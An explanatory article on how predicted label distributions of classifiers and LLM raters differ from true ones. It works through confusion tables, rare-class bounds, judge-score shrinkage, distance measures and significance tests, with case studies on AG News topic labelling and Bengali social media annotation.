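# Comparing predicted and true label distributions in the evaluation of classifiers and AI raters

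## What a label distribution is, and why accuracy does not determine it

A classifier is a program that sorts items into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and not spam, news stories into topics, or exam answers into right and wrong. Researchers test a classifier on items whose correct labels, called the true labels, are already known, usually from human annotators or an answer key. The most common summary of the test is overall accuracy, the share of items for which the classifier's label matches the true label.

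Accuracy depends on whether each item is labeled correctly, but many people who use classifiers care more about totals. A government may want to know how many roofs in a city have solar panels, and a company that tests a chatbot may want to know what percentage of its answers break a rule. These totals come from the predicted label distribution, which is the share of items in a dataset that the classifier assigns to each label. Ideally it is close to the true label distribution, the share of items that carry each true label. The distribution gap is the difference between the two for each label, including its direction. For example, a classifier might give three percentage points too many "yes" labels and therefore three points too few "no" labels.

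Machine learning researchers call estimating such shares "quantification". The simplest method, "classify and count", is to run a classifier and count its labels. A low error rate limits how far these counts can be from the true ones, but for rare labels that limit is very wide relative to the true count.

### The confusion table

A confusion table counts items by true label and predicted label. dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying with Only Positive Training Data*, give a made-up example with two labels and 1,500 items:

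| | Predicted yes | Predicted no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly yes | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |
| Truly no | 170 | 330 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |

The 830 items in the top-left cell are true positives (TP), and the 170 next to them, which the classifier missed, are false negatives (FN). In the second row, the 170 items it wrongly accepted are false positives (FP), and the remaining 330 are true negatives (TN). The right-hand totals are the true label distribution, and the bottom totals are the predicted one.

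This classifier mislabels 340 items, so its accuracy is 77%. It still predicts the correct number of yes labels, 1,000, because it wrongly labels one item yes for every true yes it misses.

The same table gives three rates. Prevalence is the true share of one class, here 1,000 out of 1,500, or 67% for "yes". Sensitivity is the share of truly positive items that the classifier labels positive, TP / (TP + FN), which here is 830 out of 1,000, or 83%. Specificity is the share of truly negative items that it labels negative, here 330 out of 500, or 66%. Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from one row of the table, so neither changes merely because a dataset has more items of one class. Accuracy does change, because it is the average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by the prevalence of each class.

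### Two identities and a bound

Suppose there are n items. The classifier's errors are the false positives and the false negatives together, so

error rate = 1 − accuracy = (FP + FN) / n.

The number of items it labels yes is TP + FP, and the number that truly are yes is TP + FN. Subtract the second from the first and the TP cancels:

predicted share − true share = (FP − FN) / n.

Accuracy depends on the sum of the two kinds of error, while the gap depends on their difference. Neither number can be negative, so their difference cannot exceed their sum. Accuracy therefore sets only an upper limit on the gap, which is at most 1 − accuracy in either direction. For a classifier with 95% accuracy, that limit is five percentage points.

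The gap falls below that maximum when false positives and false negatives cancel. Each cancelling pair adds two errors but leaves the gap unchanged, so the error rate equals the size of the gap plus 2 × min(FP, FN) / n. In the table above, all 340 errors cancel, so the gap is zero.

The same reasoning works for any number of classes. In a set of news topics, for example, stories wrongly labeled "sports" raise the predicted share of sports, and sports stories given another label lower it. The gap between the predicted and true shares is at most the sum of these two kinds of error, each measured as a share of all stories. Adding these sums over all topics counts each misclassified story twice, once under its true topic and once under its predicted topic, so the absolute gaps add up to at most twice the error rate. Half the total of the absolute gaps is the total variation distance, one of several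 measures of how far apart two distributions are, and it is therefore at most the error rate.

Geographers use this split when they check maps. Buenemann, Coetzee and colleagues (2023), in *Errors in soil maps*, compared seven soil maps of Namibia with 327 field samples and found that the maps showed the correct topsoil texture at only 13% to 42% of the sites. They divided the total disagreement into "quantity disagreement", which is the half-sum just described, and "allocation disagreement", which is the rest, such as the right amount of sand drawn in the wrong place. For the individual soil textures, quantity accounted for about 55% of the disagreement and allocation for 45%. Two maps with the same accuracy could have very different amounts of quantity disagreement, and a planner who needs only the total area of sandy soil would have good reason to prefer the map with less.

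The bound also gives a minimum rate of disagreement when only the two label distributions are known. Total variation distance is commonly defined as the smallest probability of a mismatch under any pairing of two distributions, and *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) uses this definition in one of its proofs. So if annotators labelled 30% of a set of comments hostile and a classifier labelled 42% of them hostile, at least 12% of the classifier's labels must disagree with the annotators'. The actual rate of disagreement could be much higher.

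### Why the bound helps so little with rare classes

The bound is measured in percentage points of the whole dataset, so it is weak for rare classes. For a class that makes up half the items, 95% accuracy keeps the predicted share between 45% and 55%, which many people would accept. For a class that makes up 5% of the items, the same accuracy allows a predicted share anywhere from 0% to 10%, an error as large as the class itself.

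Consider 1,000 items of which 50 are positive, and three classifiers that each make exactly 50 errors:

| Classifier | FP | FN | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share labelled positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 25 | 25 | 95% | 50% | 97.4% | 5% |
| Never positive | 0 | 50 | 95% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Over-inclusive | 50 | 0 | 95% | 100% | 94.7% | 10% |

If the items were a chatbot's answers and "positive" meant a dangerous answer, one team would correctly report that 5% of the answers are dangerous, another would report 0%, and a third would report 10%. All three could truthfully say that their classifier is 95% accurate. The never-positive classifier reaches that accuracy without using the content of the answers. The over-inclusive one finds every dangerous answer, though half of the answers it flags are safe. For some jobs, such as a first screening before human review,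 it would be the best of the three despite its overestimate.

When a class is even rarer, a given accuracy can guarantee a wrong count. If only 10 of the 1,000 items are positive and the classifier again makes 50 errors, at most 10 of those errors can be false negatives, so at least 40 must be false positives. The classifier therefore labels between 40 and 60 items positive, which overstates the class at least fourfold despite 95% accuracy.

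### Right proportions, wrong items

Conversely, a close match between the distributions does not show that individual items are labeled correctly. In the example of 1,000 items with 50 positives, a rater could ignore the content of each item and label it positive at random with a probability of 5%. The expected number of positive labels would be 50, the same as the true number. The random and true labels would agree on "positive" for an expected 0.05 × 0.05 of the items and on "negative" for 0.95 × 0.95 of them, giving an expected accuracy of 90.5%. But on average the rater would find only 2.5 of the 50 real positives.

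A single draw typically differs from 50 by about seven items. The lottery still predicts the share of positives much better than the never-positive and over-inclusive classifiers do, even though both are more accurate.

If the true labels in a dataset are half yes and half no, a classifier that mislabels every item has an accuracy of zero, but its label distribution exactly matches the true one.

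### The measured share

Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence together fix the share of items that a classifier will label positive, apart from chance variation. A fraction of the items equal to the prevalence is truly positive, and the classifier accepts a share of those equal to its sensitivity. The rest are truly negative, and it wrongly accepts a share of those equal to 1 − specificity. Hence

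measured share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

*Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (Kloos, Karch and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical classifier that correctly labels 98% of roofs with solar panels and 97% of roofs without them. In a town of 1,000 houses, 100 of them with panels, it correctly labels 98 of the 100 as having panels and mislabels 3% of the other 900, which is 27. Its total is therefore 125 roofs with panels, a quarter too many, even though its accuracy is 97.1%. The total is too high because the 3% error rate applies to nine times as many houses as the 2% error rate. The total would still be a quarter too high in a larger sample. In a city of 10,000 houses, 1,000 of them with panels, the same classifier would label 1,250 as having them.

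For fixed sensitivity and specificity, only one prevalence makes the errors cancel:

(1 − specificity) / [(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − specificity)].

For the solar panel classifier, the balancing prevalence is 0.03 / 0.05, or 60%. The classifier will report too many roofs with panels in any town where the true share is below 60%, and too few where it is above. Dos Reis and colleagues point out that the error grows linearly as the true share moves away from the balancing prevalence, and they illustrate this with flight data from two species of mosquito. The classifier in their table gets a perfect count only because its balancing prevalence, 67%, is also the prevalence in the table. Given 500 yes items and 1,000 no items instead, it will label about 755 of them yes, or 50% when the true share is 33%.

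This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the mix of items changes, but they often don't. A new batch may also contain harder items, and then even the balancing point moves.

The formula also applies to the lottery, which has a sensitivity of 5% and a specificity of 95%. With those values, the measured share is 5% at every prevalence, so it would stay at 5% even if the real share of positives rose to 20%.

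### Raters, and how counts become scores

Sometimes people run a classifier only to count how many items get each label. A rater is a classifier whose verdicts people use to measure other AI systems' outputs or a body of texts. Today the rater is often a large language model, and researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge". The rater decides whether each of a system's answers is correct, and the share it accepts (its acceptance rate) becomes the system's score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes this as common practice. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) notes that people often treat the raw verdicts as direct measurements of quality, and that the formula for the measured share also applies to win rates, where the rater picks the better of two answers.

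So the score is a predicted share and has the same problems as any other. A rater that accepts everything gives every system 100%. Lee and colleagues also consider a more ordinary rater, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. By the formula, this rater gives a score of 60% to a system that is right half the time and 84% to one that is right 90% of the time. The score is too high for the weaker system and too low for the stronger one, which shrinks the real difference between them from 40 points to 24.

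The shrinkage is the same along the whole scale. Between any two systems, the rater multiplies the true difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a quantity that statisticians call Youden's J, provided it makes errors at the same rates on both. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that developers should choose raters by this number, since the resulting scores feed into decisions such as whether to release a model. They compare two raters on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% truly violate a policy:

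| | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy | Youden's J | Reported violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 133 | 20 | 85% | 0.61 | 19.6% |
| Judge B | 69 | 36 | 90% | 0.49 | 11.6% |

Collot and colleagues prefer Judge A. That is reasonable for ranking models, because a true difference of ten points between two models would show up as about six points with Judge A and about five with Judge B. But Judge A also reports more than twice the real rate of violations, while Judge B is off by three points. Judge B is therefore better for publishing the rate itself without correcting for the rater's errors. The choice of rater depends on how the score will be used, and accuracy alone is not enough to decide which rater is better for either purpose.

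### Two meanings of "calibration"

People who work with raters use the word "calibration" in two senses, and neither is the same as a match between label distributions.

A classifier that outputs probabilities is well calibrated when those probabilities match how often items are positive. For example, 70% of the items it gives a 70% chance of being positive should be positive. The average of well-calibrated probabilities over the dataset equals the prevalence, but the labels can still have the wrong proportions because a cut-off turns each probability into a yes or a no. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, a classifier that gave every item a 5% chance would be perfectly calibrated, but with a cut-off at 50% it would label none of them positive. One could average the probabilities instead of counting labels, though Collot and colleagues describe this as the less common practice.

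The other sense involves checking a rater against people. Lee and colleagues' "calibration dataset" and Fiedler's "calibration set" are items that both humans and the rater have labelled, used to estimate the rater's sensitivity and specificity. "Validation sample" is a less confusing name. Collecting one does not change the rater's verdicts, but the estimates help show how far the acceptance rate is likely to be from the truth.

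## News topics: measures of the gap, computed on one confusion table

AG News is a collection of short English news stories, each with one of four topics: World, Sports, Business, or science and technology ("Tech" below). The full dataset is balanced, with 31,900 stories per topic according to *ISBC* (2026). Lin and You (2024), in *COBias and Debias*, gave 5,000 randomly chosen test stories to Llama-2-13B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, and published this confusion table:

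| True topic | Labelled World | Labelled Sports | Labelled Business | Labelled Tech | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1,093 | 64 | 126 | 3 | 1,286 | 85% |
| Sports | 9 | 1,247 | 14 | 0 | 1,270 | 98% |
| Business | 25 | 4 | 1,167 | 8 | 1,204 | 97% |
| Tech | 156 | 27 | 822 | 235 | 1,240 | 19% |
| Total | 1,283 | 1,342 | 2,129 | 246 | 5,000 | 74.8% |

The model labelled 822 of the 1,240 Tech stories Business and recognized only 235 of them as Tech.

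This is a bad case even for Llama-2-13B, whose accuracy over three prompts, each with a different example story, averaged 48% on Tech and 79.9% overall. The smaller Llama-2-7B reached 86.4% overall. Both models are now far behind the best ones, so the table is useful here mainly for its arithmetic. But a newer model also used some topics far too often in a 2026 test on another set of news stories, described at the end of this section.

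### Gaps and ratios

The simplest comparison is topic by topic. The table below shows the gap for each topic and the ratio of the predicted share to the true share.

| Topic | True share | Predicted share | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 25.72% | 25.66% | −0.06 | 1.00 |
| Sports | 25.40% | 26.84% | +1.44 | 1.06 |
| Business | 24.08% | 42.58% | +18.50 | 1.77 |
| Tech | 24.80% | 4.92% | −19.88 | 0.20 |

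The gaps add up to zero because each misclassified story lowers one topic's count by one and raises another's by one. World has almost no gap, but the model still made 383 errors involving that topic. It missed 193 World stories and wrongly labeled 190 others as World.

With four topics of similar size, gaps and ratios lead to much the same conclusions, but they differ when a class is rare. Lin and You also tested GPT-3.5 on choosing which of five relations holds between two drugs mentioned in a sentence. The rarest relation, "Interaction", was the correct label for 1.7% of the sentences, but the model chose it for 41%. The gap of 39 points is large, but the ratio is more useful to someone counting such cases with the model, because it shows that their count would be about 24 times the true number.

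### One number for the whole distribution

Reducing each model's gaps to a single number makes it easier to compare several models. Here p is the true share of a topic and q is its predicted share.

Total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute gaps, is

½ × (0.0006 + 0.0144 + 0.1850 + 0.1988) = 0.199.

About 20% of the stories would need a different label for the two distributions to match. The error rate is 25.2%, or 1,258 stories. Of these errors, 997 contribute to the difference between the distributions, and the other 261 cancel out.

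Mean absolute error is the average absolute gap, which is here 0.3988 / 4 = 0.100. It contains the same information as total variation distance, but its size depends on the number of classes. If a model moves 10% of the items from one class to another, the mean absolute error is 0.10 with two classes and 0.02 with ten. Total variation distance is 0.10 in both cases, which makes it easier to compare across datasets.

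Relative absolute error divides each absolute gap by the true share before averaging:

¼ × (0.002 + 0.057 + 0.768 + 0.802) = 0.407.

The average topic's share is therefore off by 41% of its true size.

Kullback-Leibler divergence comes from information theory. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the classes:

0.0006 − 0.0140 − 0.1373 + 0.4011 = 0.250.

Individual terms can be negative, but the total cannot. Most of the total comes from Tech, because the logarithm grows quickly when a predicted share is a small fraction of the true one. Swapping p and q changes the result to 0.177, so anyone who reports this measure should say which distribution came first.

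Jensen-Shannon divergence removes that ambiguity because it is the same in either order. It is calculated by averaging the two distributions, which gives shares of 25.69%, 26.12%, 33.33% and 14.86%, and taking the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each original distribution from this average. The two divergences are 0.042 and 0.057, and their mean, 0.049, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Its maximum is ln 2, or 0.693. Some software uses base-2 logarithms, which would give 0.071, or reports the square root, which would give 0.222, so published values are not always comparable.

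### When the measures disagree

These measures can put two models in opposite orders. Suppose that half of a newspaper's stories are about sports, 45% about business, and 5% are obituaries:

| | Sports | Business | Obituaries | Mean absolute error | Relative absolute error | Kullback-Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 50% | 45% | 5% | | | |
| Model 1 | 56% | 39% | 5% | 0.040 | 0.084 | 0.008 |
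| Model 2 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.027 | 0.296 | 0.042 |

Model 2 has the lower mean absolute error because its predicted topic counts are off by fewer stories in total. But it misses four fifths of the obituaries, so it does much worse on relative absolute error and Kullback-Leibler divergence. It also does worse on Jensen-Shannon divergence. An editor who assigns reporters in proportion to the number of stories would prefer Model 2, and one who wants to know how common obituaries are would prefer Model 1.

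### Labels with an order

None of these measures takes account of any order among the labels. That is fine for news topics, but it loses information for ratings. Suppose people and two models rate the same answers from one to five stars:

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Model A | 10% | 20% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
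| Model B | 0% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% |

Both models have a total variation distance of 0.10, but Model A's distribution differs only by a shift from three stars to four, while Model B's differs by a shift from the lowest rating to the highest.

The earth mover's distance measures how much share has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Calculating it for a rating scale means finding the share of answers below each boundary between neighbouring ratings in each distribution, then adding up the absolute differences. Model A differs from people at only one of the four boundaries, by 0.1, so its distance is 0.1. Model B differs by 0.1 at all four, so its distance is 0.4. Dividing by the number of boundaries gives the normalized match distance, which runs from 0 to 1. It is 0.025 for Model A and 0.1 for Model B.

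In this example, the distances of 0.1 and 0.4 stars are also the differences in average rating, because each model only moves ratings upward. A model that avoids both ends of the scale can have the right average and still be some distance from the true distribution. The measure assumes that all steps on the scale are equal, which may be false if people treat one star as a category of its own.

### Zero counts and smoothing

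Model B's Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite because the formula divides by the predicted share, and Model B never gives one star. Relative absolute error divides by the true share, so it is undefined when a class is absent from the true labels. Total variation distance, mean absolute error and Jensen-Shannon divergence have neither problem.

The usual fix is additive smoothing, which adds a small amount ε to every share and then rescales the shares to sum to one. A common choice for n items is ε = 1/(2n), which is equivalent to adding half an item to every class.

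Smoothing produces a finite number, but that number partly depends on the size of the dataset. With the shares in the rating table, Model B's smoothed Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.24 for 100 answers, 0.46 for 1,000, and 0.69 for 10,000, although the model behaves the same way in all three cases. Relative absolute error also depends on the size of the dataset, because each item that a model wrongly puts in a truly absent class adds 2 to the sum over classes, as much as a 200% error in the share of an ordinary class. A paper that uses either measure on data with empty classes should therefore report ε and the number of items.

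### Sebastiani's comparison of measures

In *Evaluation Measures for Quantification*, Sebastiani (2018) set out the properties a good measure should have and checked nine measures against them. All nine have four of these properties. They are never negative, and they are zero only when the two distributions are identical. They rise when a model overestimates one class further and underestimates another further by the same amount. If two models predict the same shares for some classes, those classes do not affect which model scores better.

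The other four properties separate the measures:

- Maximum: the worst possible score is the same for every dataset.
- Impartiality: overestimating a class by some amount counts as much as underestimating it by that amount.
- Relativity: an error of a given size counts more when the class is rarer.
- Absoluteness: an error of a given size counts the same however common the class is.

No measure can have both relativity and absoluteness, and Sebastiani argues that the choice between them depends on the application. He illustrates relativity with estimates of causes of death. If a disease causes 0.01% of deaths, an estimate of 1.01% could suggest an epidemic, while an estimate of 11% for a disease that causes 10% would not be alarming. He illustrates absoluteness with an airline that sells extra tickets because some passengers will not show up. Predicting 5% no-shows when the true figure is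 10% leaves as many seats empty as predicting 15% when it is 20%.

| Measure | Maximum | Impartiality | Relativity | Absoluteness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | no | yes | no | yes |
| Squared error | no | yes | no | yes |
| Normalized absolute error | yes | yes | no | no |
| Relative absolute error | no | yes | yes | no |
| Normalized relative absolute error | yes | yes | no | no |
| Discordance ratio | no | no | yes | no |
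| Kullback-Leibler divergence | no | no | no | no |
| Normalized Kullback-Leibler divergence | yes | no | no | no |
| Pearson divergence | no | no | no | no |

"Absolute error" is the mean absolute error computed above. It lacks the maximum property because its worst possible value depends on the true distribution and the number of classes. For the 5,000 news stories, the worst possible value is 0.38. Dividing the absolute error by this value gives the normalized version, which always ranges from 0 to 1 but loses absoluteness because the divisor changes with the true distribution.

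No measure has every property Sebastiani asks for, even allowing for the conflict between relativity and absoluteness. He would give up the maximum property first, because without it some datasets weigh more than others in an average, but they do so for every model alike. He therefore prefers absolute error and relative absolute error. His closing recommendations accidentally swap the two, but his definitions and table correctly show that relative absolute error gives more weight to errors on rare classes.

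Kullback-Leibler divergence, the second most common measure in the literature Sebastiani surveyed, lacks all four properties. If the true share of a class is 10%, a prediction of 5% gives a divergence of 0.021 and a prediction of 15% gives 0.011, so it penalizes the underestimate about twice as much. Jensen-Shannon divergence, which he did not examine, has the same flaw, with values of 0.0046 and 0.0029, even though swapping the two distributions does not change its value.

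Kullback-Leibler values also vary widely. Sebastiani compares estimates of 1.01% and 2% for a class that contains 1% of the items. The second estimate's absolute error is 100 times that of the first, but its divergence is more than 6,000 times as large. An average divergence over many datasets therefore mostly reflects the dataset with the worst estimate. Some users may want blatant errors to dominate, as Sebastiani acknowledges, but that should be a deliberate choice.

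His analysis influenced LeQua 2022, a competition in estimating class shares (Esuli, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2021, *LeQua@CLEF2022*). Teams estimated either the shares of positive and negative Amazon reviews or the shares of 28 product categories. The organizers ranked teams by relative absolute error and also reported absolute error. They dropped Kullback-Leibler divergence because it treats over- and underestimates differently and is very sensitive to outliers.

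The organizers' ranking measure put a lot of weight on rare categories. For each test sample, they drew the true shares at random, with every possible distribution equally likely. With 28 categories, the smallest has an expected share of 1/28², or about 1.3 reviews in a sample of 1,000. Overestimating such a category by one review is a relative error of nearly 80%.

### Telling a gap from chance

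A gap measured on a sample of stories may be partly due to which stories happened to be in it. The predicted and true shares describe the same stories, unlike the results of two separate opinion polls. Correctly labelled stories cancel out of the gap, so only the errors contribute to its uncertainty.

For one class, with every other label counted as a "no", the gap is (FP − FN) / n, as in the previous section. Its standard error is

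√(FP + FN − (FP − FN)² / n) / n.

For Sports, FP is 95 and FN is 23, so the gap is 72 / 5,000, or 1.44 points. The standard error is √(118 − 1.04) / 5,000, or 0.22 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 1.9 points. The formula for two separate polls would give a standard error of 0.88 points and an interval from −0.3 to 3.2. A researcher who used it would wrongly conclude that the Sports gap could easily be due to chance.

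McNemar's test uses the same idea. If the model doesn't systematically overpredict or underpredict a label, each error is equally likely to be a false positive or a false negative. The test statistic is (FP − FN)² / (FP + FN), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. It is 43.9 for Sports but only 0.02 for World, despite World's 383 errors. When there are few errors, an exact calculation is safer. If a rater makes 20 errors on 200 answers and 14 are false positives, the gap is four percentage points, but 20 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 12% of the time.

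With more than two classes, running McNemar's test on each class separately raises the chance of a false alarm. The Stuart-Maxwell test checks all the gaps at once:

1. List the difference FP − FN for every class except one. The last class is redundant because the differences add up to zero. Call this list d.
2. Build a square table S. Its diagonal holds FP + FN for each class, and the other cells hold minus the number of items that the model confused between the two classes, in either direction.
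3. Compute dᵀS⁻¹d and compare it with a chi-squared distribution that has one degree of freedom fewer than there are classes.

For the four news topics, the Stuart-Maxwell statistic is 1,044, where anything above 7.8 is significant at the 5% level. Bhapkar's test is similar but estimates the variance without assuming that the gaps are zero. If the Stuart-Maxwell statistic is X, Bhapkar's is X / (1 − X/n), here 1,319. The two tests differ noticeably only when the gaps are large, and then both usually reject.

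A statistically significant gap may still be too small to matter, especially with thousands of items. The standard error also reflects only the uncertainty from sampling stories, not from the choice of prompt. Across Lin and You's three prompts, the model's overall accuracy had a standard deviation of seven percentage points, far more than the sampling error with 5,000 stories. Testing another prompt is therefore often more useful than labeling more stories for learning how a model usually behaves.

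### Correcting the labels by reweighting classes

Lin and You did not try to reduce the distribution gap directly. Their target was the spread in accuracy between classes, which they call Contextual Oddity Bias, or COBias. It is the average absolute difference in accuracy over all pairs of classes. The four news topics form six pairs, so for the table above

COBias = (13.2 + 11.9 + 66.0 + 1.3 + 79.2 + 78.0) / 6 = 41.6 points.

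To reduce it, they developed a method called DNIP (Debiasing as Nonlinear Integer Programming), which leaves the language model unchanged. For each story, the model assigns a probability to each of the four topic names. DNIP multiplies each probability by a fixed weight for that topic and picks the topic with the highest product. Suppose a story has a probability of 0.5 for Business and 0.4 for Tech. With weights of 0.5 and 1, the products are 0.25 and 0.4, so the label changes from Business to Tech.

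The weights come from a scale such as 1/30, 2/30 and so on up to 1. A search program uses labelled training stories to look for the combination that minimizes the error rate plus a multiple of COBias, minus a term that rewards overlap between the predicted and true members of each class. The usual gradient-based methods do not work because tiny changes in the weights can flip labels abruptly. Lin and You used simulated annealing, which tries random changes, keeps the improvements, and sometimes accepts a worse combination early on to avoid getting stuck.

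On the same 5,000 stories, the results before and after were:

| | Before DNIP | After DNIP |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 74.8% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy on Tech | 19% | 84% |
| Accuracy on Business | 97% | 85% |
| COBias | 41.6 points | 6.9 points |
| Total variation distance | 0.199 | 0.014 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.100 | 0.007 |
| Relative absolute error | 0.407 | 0.028 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.250 | 0.0006 |
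| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.049 | 0.00015 |

Total variation distance fell by a factor of 14 and Kullback-Leibler divergence by a factor of about 400. For small gaps, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so reporting that "the divergence fell by 99.8%" makes the improvement sound larger than it is.

The remaining gap is larger than chance alone would typically produce. If this many errors had no systematic lean, the total variation distance would average about 0.005, because random errors don't cancel exactly. The actual distance is almost three times that. The Stuart-Maxwell statistic is 20.4, and a value that large would occur by chance in about one in 7,000 samples. The predicted share for World is now 1.4 points too low.

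DNIP also changed the kind of errors that remain. Tech stories labelled Business fell from 822 to 138, while Business stories labelled Tech rose from 8 to 130. Total errors fell from 1,258 to 592, but errors that cancel out in the label distribution rose from 261 to 521. The weights improved the boundary between topics but not the model's ability to tell hard Tech stories from hard Business stories.

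Averaged over the three prompts, accuracy on AG News rose from 79.9% to 87.9% and COBias fell from 28.3 to 6.3 points. *Ensemble Debiasing Across Class and Sample Levels for Fairer Prompting Accuracy* (Lin, Wang and You, 2025) compares DNIP with two later corrections, again on Llama-2-13B. FuRud, which can adjust the same topic's probability by different amounts in different stories, reached 86.8% accuracy and a COBias of 10.9 points. DCS, which chooses for each class between a fixed weight and a FuRud-style adjustment, reached 88.2% and 6.2 points. On this dataset, the extra flexibility gained almost nothing over simple weights.

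DNIP needs labelled stories, unlike methods that estimate a prompt's bias toward each label without them. Ten labelled examples helped in Lin and You's tests, and accuracy stopped improving at around 500. The method also needs a probability for every class, which some commercial models do not provide.

Equal accuracy across classes is also a different goal from correct proportions. The solar panel classifier in the previous section had a COBias of only one point and still counted a quarter too many roofs. The drug sentences in Lin and You's study are a more extreme case. About 83% of them belong to the class "Negative", meaning no interaction. DNIP reduced COBias on this task from 45.6 to 7.5 points, but its accuracy on Negative was only 42%. Even if the model had labelled all the sentences from other classes Negative, the predicted share of Negative could not have exceeded 52%, so it was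 at least 31 points too low. Anyone who needs correct totals should therefore check them directly, whatever the COBias.

### Stories with several topics

Some news stories have more than one topic. A story about a mining company's profits might count as both "earnings" and "gold". The classifier then makes a separate yes/no decision for each topic, and a topic's positive rate is the share of stories that get a yes. These rates no longer add up to 100%, so one topic's rate can be too high without any other being too low. Total variation distance across topics therefore no longer applies. Instead, one can treat each topic as its own two-class problem, test it with McNemar's test, and average the absolute gaps over the topics.

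In *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, Kumar (2026) made this comparison on 1,000 Reuters stories from 1987 with 20 possible topics. Kumar used LLaDA-8B, a language model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The positive rates differed from the true rates by an average of 10.45 percentage points for the basic version and 5.54 points for the version further trained to follow instructions.

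Both figures are large for this dataset. The stories have 1.2 topics each on average, so the average topic applies to about 6% of them. The basic version's typical error was therefore larger than the typical rate it was estimating. It assigned company earnings, the most common topic, too often, and several rare commodities not often enough. The instruction-trained version's estimates were closer on most topics, and its macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives every topic equal weight, was 67.2, compared with 38.2 for the basic version. Kumar cautions that the comparison does not show which part of the extra training made the difference.

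The format of the question can cause a much larger gap than the choice of model. The results above come from asking about each topic in a separate prompt. When Kumar instead asked about all 20 topics in one prompt, the basic model answered yes to "earnings" for every story, though only about 40% were about earnings. "Earnings" was first in the list, and when Kumar changed the order, the surplus of yes answers moved to whichever topic was now first. Averaging the answers over two random orders did not solve the problem, and averaging over four or eight still gave worse results than separate prompts on most scores.

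Kumar's software can also set the cut-off for a yes so that the average number of topics predicted per story matches the true average on 200 labelled stories. This corrects the total number of yes answers, but too many for earnings can still offset too few for rare commodities, so each topic's positive rate needs a separate check.

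## Bengali social media comments: rare labels and misleading agreement

Models that label the same items can agree almost all the time without agreeing on a single rare case. For *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 58,000 comments, mostly in Bengali, from Facebook, X, YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and the video app Likee. Each comment needed four labels: one of eight topics, a sentiment, whether it was hateful, and whether it was sarcastic.

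OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok labelled the comments. Each labelled a different quarter of the comments, and all four labelled a shared 20%. The researchers do not say which versions they used. Human annotators labelled 500 comments using the same guidelines.

The guidelines included a rule to label unclear comments "Other" for topic, "Neutral" for sentiment, and "No" for hatefulness and sarcasm. Pramanik and colleagues conclude that the instructions made the models overuse these fallback labels, an effect they call "instruction-induced label collapse".

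### Label counts for 500 comments

| Task | Label | People | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Other | 291 | 427 | 169 | 390 | 441 |
| | National | 96 | 47 | 191 | 51 | 27 |
| | Entertainment | 29 | 7 | 54 | 12 | 11 |
| | International | 24 | 8 | 23 | 7 | 5 |
| | Technology | 20 | 2 | 25 | 4 | 2 |
| | Economy | 18 | 4 | 19 | 11 | 6 |
| | Sports | 12 | 3 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
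| | Education | 10 | 2 | 6 | 15 | 5 |
| Sentiment | Neutral | 316 | 446 | 173 | 460 | 470 |
| | Negative | 90 | 23 | 231 | 29 | 19 |
| | Positive | 94 | 31 | 96 | 11 | 11 |
| Hateful | Yes | 46 | 9 | 26 | 11 | 10 |
| | No | 454 | 491 | 474 | 489 | 490 |
| Sarcastic | Yes | 35 | 12 | 33 | 2 | 7 |
| | No | 465 | 488 | 467 | 498 | 493 |

People marked 46 comments hateful and ChatGPT marked 9. A program that always answered No would be 90.8% accurate. ChatGPT's accuracy must be between 89.0%, if all nine of its hateful labels are wrong, and 92.6%, if all nine are right. It is more accurate than the program only if at least five are right. Even if all nine are right, it finds fewer than one in five of the hateful comments.

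A fallback label is often the right one, so frequent use of it is not a fault in itself. Over the full dataset, the models chose Other for 51.8% of comments and Neutral for 65.3%. Pramanik and colleagues present these shares as evidence of collapse, but people chose Other for 58% and Neutral for 63% of the 500 comments they labeled. The comparison is rough because the 500 are a stratified sample, whose mix of comments may differ from the full dataset's. Each model's counts on those 500 comments are better evidence.

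### The bias ratio and the miss rate

Pramanik and colleagues summarize the counts with a "bias ratio", the four models' average count for a label divided by the human count. For hateful comments, the models' average is 14, so the ratio is 14 / 46, or 0.30. The ratio is 0.39 for sarcastic comments and about 1.23 for both Other and Neutral. They report different ratios in the paper's text (0.20, 0.25, 1.29 and 1.27), which do not follow from the published counts.

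The paper also reports that the models missed 79.9% of the hateful comments and 75.0% of the sarcastic ones. A miss rate should be 1 − sensitivity, which requires checking the models' labels for each comment that people labelled Yes. These figures seem to come from subtracting totals instead. In the paper's overview diagram, the models labelled an average of 1.85% of comments hateful, or 9.25 out of 500. Subtracting 9.25 from the 46 comments that people labelled hateful leaves 36.75, the average number of "misses" the paper reports. This calculation treats every Yes from a model as correct, and it apparently uses an older set of counts.

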